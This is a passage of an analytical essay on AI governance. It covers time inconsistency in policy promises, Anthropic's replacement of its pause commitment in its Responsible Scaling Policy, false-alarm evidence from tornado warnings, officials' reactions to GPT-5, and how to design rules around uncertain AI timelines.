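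Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the company's delay, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen below their offer price a few days earlier, so a move of that size was not unusual. Even if the announcement caused the rise, the price can't show whether investors had changed their minds about the pace of AI or only about Anthropic.

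## What happens to the credibility of AI policy when expectations shift?

AI policies can lose credibility in two ways when people change their minds about how soon powerful AI will arrive. If it seems to be coming sooner, pausing at some level of capability starts to look like a bigger sacrifice, which gives anyone who promised to pause a reason to back out. If it seems to be coming later, people who warned about it appear to have been wrong, and officials feel free to ignore them. The second happened in August 2025 and the first in February 2026.

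### Promises that will be inconvenient to keep

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why people may not believe a government that sincerely announces the best policy. One of their examples was building on a flood plain. The government would like people to think it will never build dams there, so that nobody builds houses there. But once people have built houses, the government will want to protect them. People expect this, so they build anyway. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*.

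Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. In a simple version of their model, the central bank's loss each year is

loss = ½ × inflation² − *b* × (inflation − expected inflation)

Inflation does damage, but surprise inflation raises employment, and the bank values each point of surprise at *b*. If the bank promises zero inflation and people believe it, its best choice is inflation of *b*, which gives a loss of −½*b*², lower than the loss of zero from keeping its promise. People who understand this expect inflation of *b* from the start, so the bank gets the inflation without the surprise, and its loss is ½*b*².

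Reputation can limit the damage. If people distrust the bank for a year after it cheats, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is

*b* × (1 − δ) / (1 + δ)

where δ is the weight the bank gives next year compared with this one. At δ = 0.9 the bank can credibly promise about 5 percent of *b*, and at δ = 0.5 only a third of *b*.

A promise to pause AI development has a similar structure. It can earn a company trust now, but the company gives up the most by keeping it when its model is most valuable and its competitors are close behind. Shorter timelines probably weaken such promises, because a company that expects the decisive years to come soon has less reason to protect its future reputation, which amounts to a lower δ.

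### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards the company would need at each. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote in the original text that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

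On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. More powerful models come out before a laboratory trial can finish.
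- Governments had done less about safety than Anthropic had hoped.
- The highest levels might demand safeguards that no company could build alone. The research organisation RAND says that the strictest level of security against theft of a model is "currently not possible".

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

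Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was franker about incentives in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the required safeguards by then without something like a pause, potentially for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed one, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He also doubted that such a policy would ever make any leading AI company slow down much unilaterally.

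This is close to what Kydland and Prescott would predict, with two differences. In their argument, a government breaks its promise even if it learns nothing new, whereas Anthropic had learned how hard it is to measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's promise also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, that from the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

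The theory also assumes that everyone sees through such a promise from the start, but in this case only some people did. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. Others took the promise as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now say AI companies' safety commitments are worth nothing.

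Anthropic's old promise changed what the company did while the targets were achievable. Karnofsky thinks it got the company to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took work from many teams with other priorities. The promise stopped working well when the next targets looked impossible to meet.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise but came to accept it. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk. They preferred a company that admits what it won't do. Their main worry is that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks may now follow Anthropic and weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

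Anthropic dropped its general promise to delay but retained two conditional ones. One applies if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, which seems unlikely to happen often while the leading companies are so closely matched. The other applies if every competitor with a model that capable can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Nine months after dropping the general promise, Anthropic chose to delay a training run by six weeks, so a company may slow down without having promised to.

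Central banks became more credible partly because governments handed control of interest rates to people with different incentives, as the UK did when it made the Bank of England independent. Anthropic has not given control of its policy to an outside body. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

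### Do early warnings weaken later ones?

Karnofsky argued against pausing alone partly because people would see it as crying wolf. Many people who worry about AI also fear that a warning that seems early will weaken later ones. The best evidence on this comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and often wrong.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things equal, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more in areas where the *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings with no tornado, was one standard deviation higher. They concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by issuing more warnings, because the added deaths from false alarms would roughly cancel the lives saved by catching more tornadoes.

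Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather about what they did when they heard the warning, which casualty records don't show. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Yet people hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. About 65 percent rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas.

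Other surveys found different results. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern US and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who *thought* false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues review earlier studies of hurricanes and floods, most of which also found no effect.

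An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, 354 psychology students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some students got advice from a decision aid on whether to salt, and the rate of false alarms varied between groups.

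Salting is worth the money whenever the chance of freezing is above 20 percent (1,000 ÷ 5,000), so even the best possible advice will often look wrong. In the group that got such advice, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt (64 percent) were false alarms. Another group's aid recommended salting more readily, and 38 of its 56 recommendations (68 percent) were false alarms. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the second group trusted the advice less, followed it less and made worse decisions, though the effect was moderate.

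Making the aid slightly more cautious than the best advice didn't help, and making it much more cautious led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both decisions and compliance more than cutting false alarms did.

These results apply only partly to AI. A tornado warning expires within an hour or so, and people in some counties hear many of them, but most warnings about AI haven't expired. A 2023 warning that AGI might arrive by 2035 hasn't failed yet, though some people may already treat it as a failure. Tornado warnings also come from one agency whose record anyone can check, whereas AI warnings come from hundreds of people, and critics can hold the worst forecast against all of them. Finally, sheltering takes a family an hour, but a pause in AI development could cost companies billions, so some listeners have a financial reason to decide that the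 last warning was false.

The weather studies therefore suggest that repeated false alarms probably weaken later warnings somewhat but don't destroy them. The finding about probabilities may carry over better to AI forecasts. The *AI 2027* scenario had a single year in its title. A reader who had instead seen "20 percent by 2027" would have less reason to call the forecast a false alarm in 2028.

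### How officials read GPT-5

David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted a comment on X on Saturday 9 August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) confirms the date and the wording. The full text, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, doesn't mention GPT-5, though people often cite the post as saying that GPT-5 had disproved AGI. Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which one company's AI improves itself and leaves the rest behind, whereas he saw the leading models clustering around similar scores. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", and said twice that the situation might change.

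Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further in a post quoted in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

One release couldn't prove that, and even Greenblatt lengthened timelines only modestly after GPT-5. Part of the disappointment also came from the model's name. A commentator quoted in the same article pointed out that OpenAI chose to call a cheap, fast model GPT-5. It could have given the name to o3 months earlier, or saved it for the experimental model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* called the choice a mistake and predicted that it would make preparing for transformative AI seem less urgent to policymakers.

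The evidence from 2026 supports some of Sacks's claims better than others. The leading companies are still close together, as he said, but that is evidence about whether one will pull far ahead, not about how fast they are all moving. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, much of it due to AI itself, is a milder form of the self-improvement that Sacks thought hadn't appeared. His claim that people must set AI's goals has held up better, since OpenAI's researchers were still choosing which ideas to pursue in the summer of 2026.

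Whether Krishnan's claim is true depends on what "imminent" meant. People who had expected AGI within a year were wrong, at least by demanding definitions such as LEAP's, but so were those who concluded from GPT-5 that progress was levelling off.

The officials' reading seems to have supported existing policy more than it changed it. The White House had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, before GPT-5 came out. Six months after the posts, Anthropic wrote that the federal government put competitiveness and growth first and that discussions of safety there had "yet to gain meaningful traction". But a disappointing model evidently didn't stop legislators everywhere. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as does the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

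#### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An impressive release can move officials the other way. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 (524 people), before ChatGPT came out, and again a year later (504 people).

| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
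|---|---|---|
| Think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

An 18-point rise in samples this large is very unlikely to be chance, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out that other events that year caused it. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. The researchers expect more jumps like this as AI advances, though GPT-5 shows that a jump can go in either direction.

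Officials' support for AI policies doesn't depend only on their beliefs about AI. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about AI's likely effects but differed over specific policies. Fifty-two percent of the officials didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, which may be one reason a single product could change so many of their answers.

### Planning around an uncertain date

An official who wants to avoid swinging with each release might plan around the median forecast. That turns out to be a poor way to plan anything slow to build. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a chance of about 20 percent that AGI arrives by 2039. (The figure is approximate because it combines medians across experts.)

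If a safeguard takes ten years to build, a government must start by 2029 to have it ready by 2039. A government that plans on the panel's median of 2050 will start in 2040.

| Start | Ready | Chance that AGI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2039 | About 20% |
| 2040 | 2050 | About 40% |

Starting in 2029 rather than 2040 would put the safeguard in place in time for an extra 20 percent of possible futures. By the logic of the salting experiment, the earlier start is worthwhile if it costs less than a fifth of the harm the safeguard would prevent. But a government that starts early will probably look foolish for a while, since even on these forecasts there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2039.

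A second problem with planning on the median is that it moves. When AI researchers' median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, the starting date for a safeguard that takes ten years to prepare moved from 2050 to 2037. Anyone who wanted such a safeguard ready for the researchers' 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 should have started in 2017, before HLMI was on most governments' agendas, and would now have to settle for a quicker, cruder safeguard.

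### Dates, triggers and rules that always apply

Governments and companies can handle uncertainty about timing in three ways when they write a rule. For example, a requirement that outside experts audit the most advanced models could start on a fixed date, start when AI reaches a measured level of capability, or start now and continue whatever happens.

| The audit starts | If dangerous AI arrives in 2032 | If it arrives in 2060 |
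|---|---|---|
| In 2040 | Eight years too late | In time, after 20 years of audits |
| When a model passes a threshold | In time, if the test works and auditors are ready | In time, at little cost until then |
| Now | In time | In time, after 34 years of audits |

Nobody can argue about whether a fixed date has arrived, and companies can prepare for it. But choosing a date means choosing a forecast. When expectations shift, the date looks too late or too early, and legislators can postpone it. A deadline decades away is also a promise that people who haven't been elected yet would have to keep, which is the time-inconsistency problem Kydland and Prescott described.

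Anthropic's original policy used triggers because they don't require a forecast, and on paper they are the easiest option. But someone must decide whether AI has met the trigger, usually when the answer matters most to the company. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards against biological misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large controlled trial.

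The next dispute of this kind may already have begun, over a threshold in the February version of Anthropic's policy. A model would reach it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but the estimate's range was wide, AI itself accounted for only part of the speed-up, and the historical rate may not match the 2018–2024 average. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold.

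Companies can also move thresholds as AI approaches them. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed an early ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability didn't justify those safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing instead. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something or because the threshold had become inconvenient.

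Naming a judge in advance would help. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. But even an honest judge can't shorten the time a safeguard takes. If a safeguard takes ten years to put in place, a trigger that fires when AI becomes dangerous fires ten years late. An earlier trigger gives more warning but is more likely to look like a false alarm.

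Rules that apply however fast AI progresses are the most credible, because keeping them doesn't become much harder as AI improves. Anthropic's new policy relies on such rules more than its old one did. It requires a public list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of the company's models, including some that only its staff use. The state laws and the EU code work similarly.

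Their weakness is that they have to be light enough to tolerate if AI stalls, so they tend to require documents. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in Anthropic's policy forces the reports to be good, and hopes that comparison between companies will improve them. The published goals are explicitly not hard commitments. Williams and Freund note that outside review of a risk report is compulsory only when the model is highly capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report, and the company judges whether both conditions are met. Even if a report concludes that the risk is unacceptable, Anthropic can release the model after explaining why.
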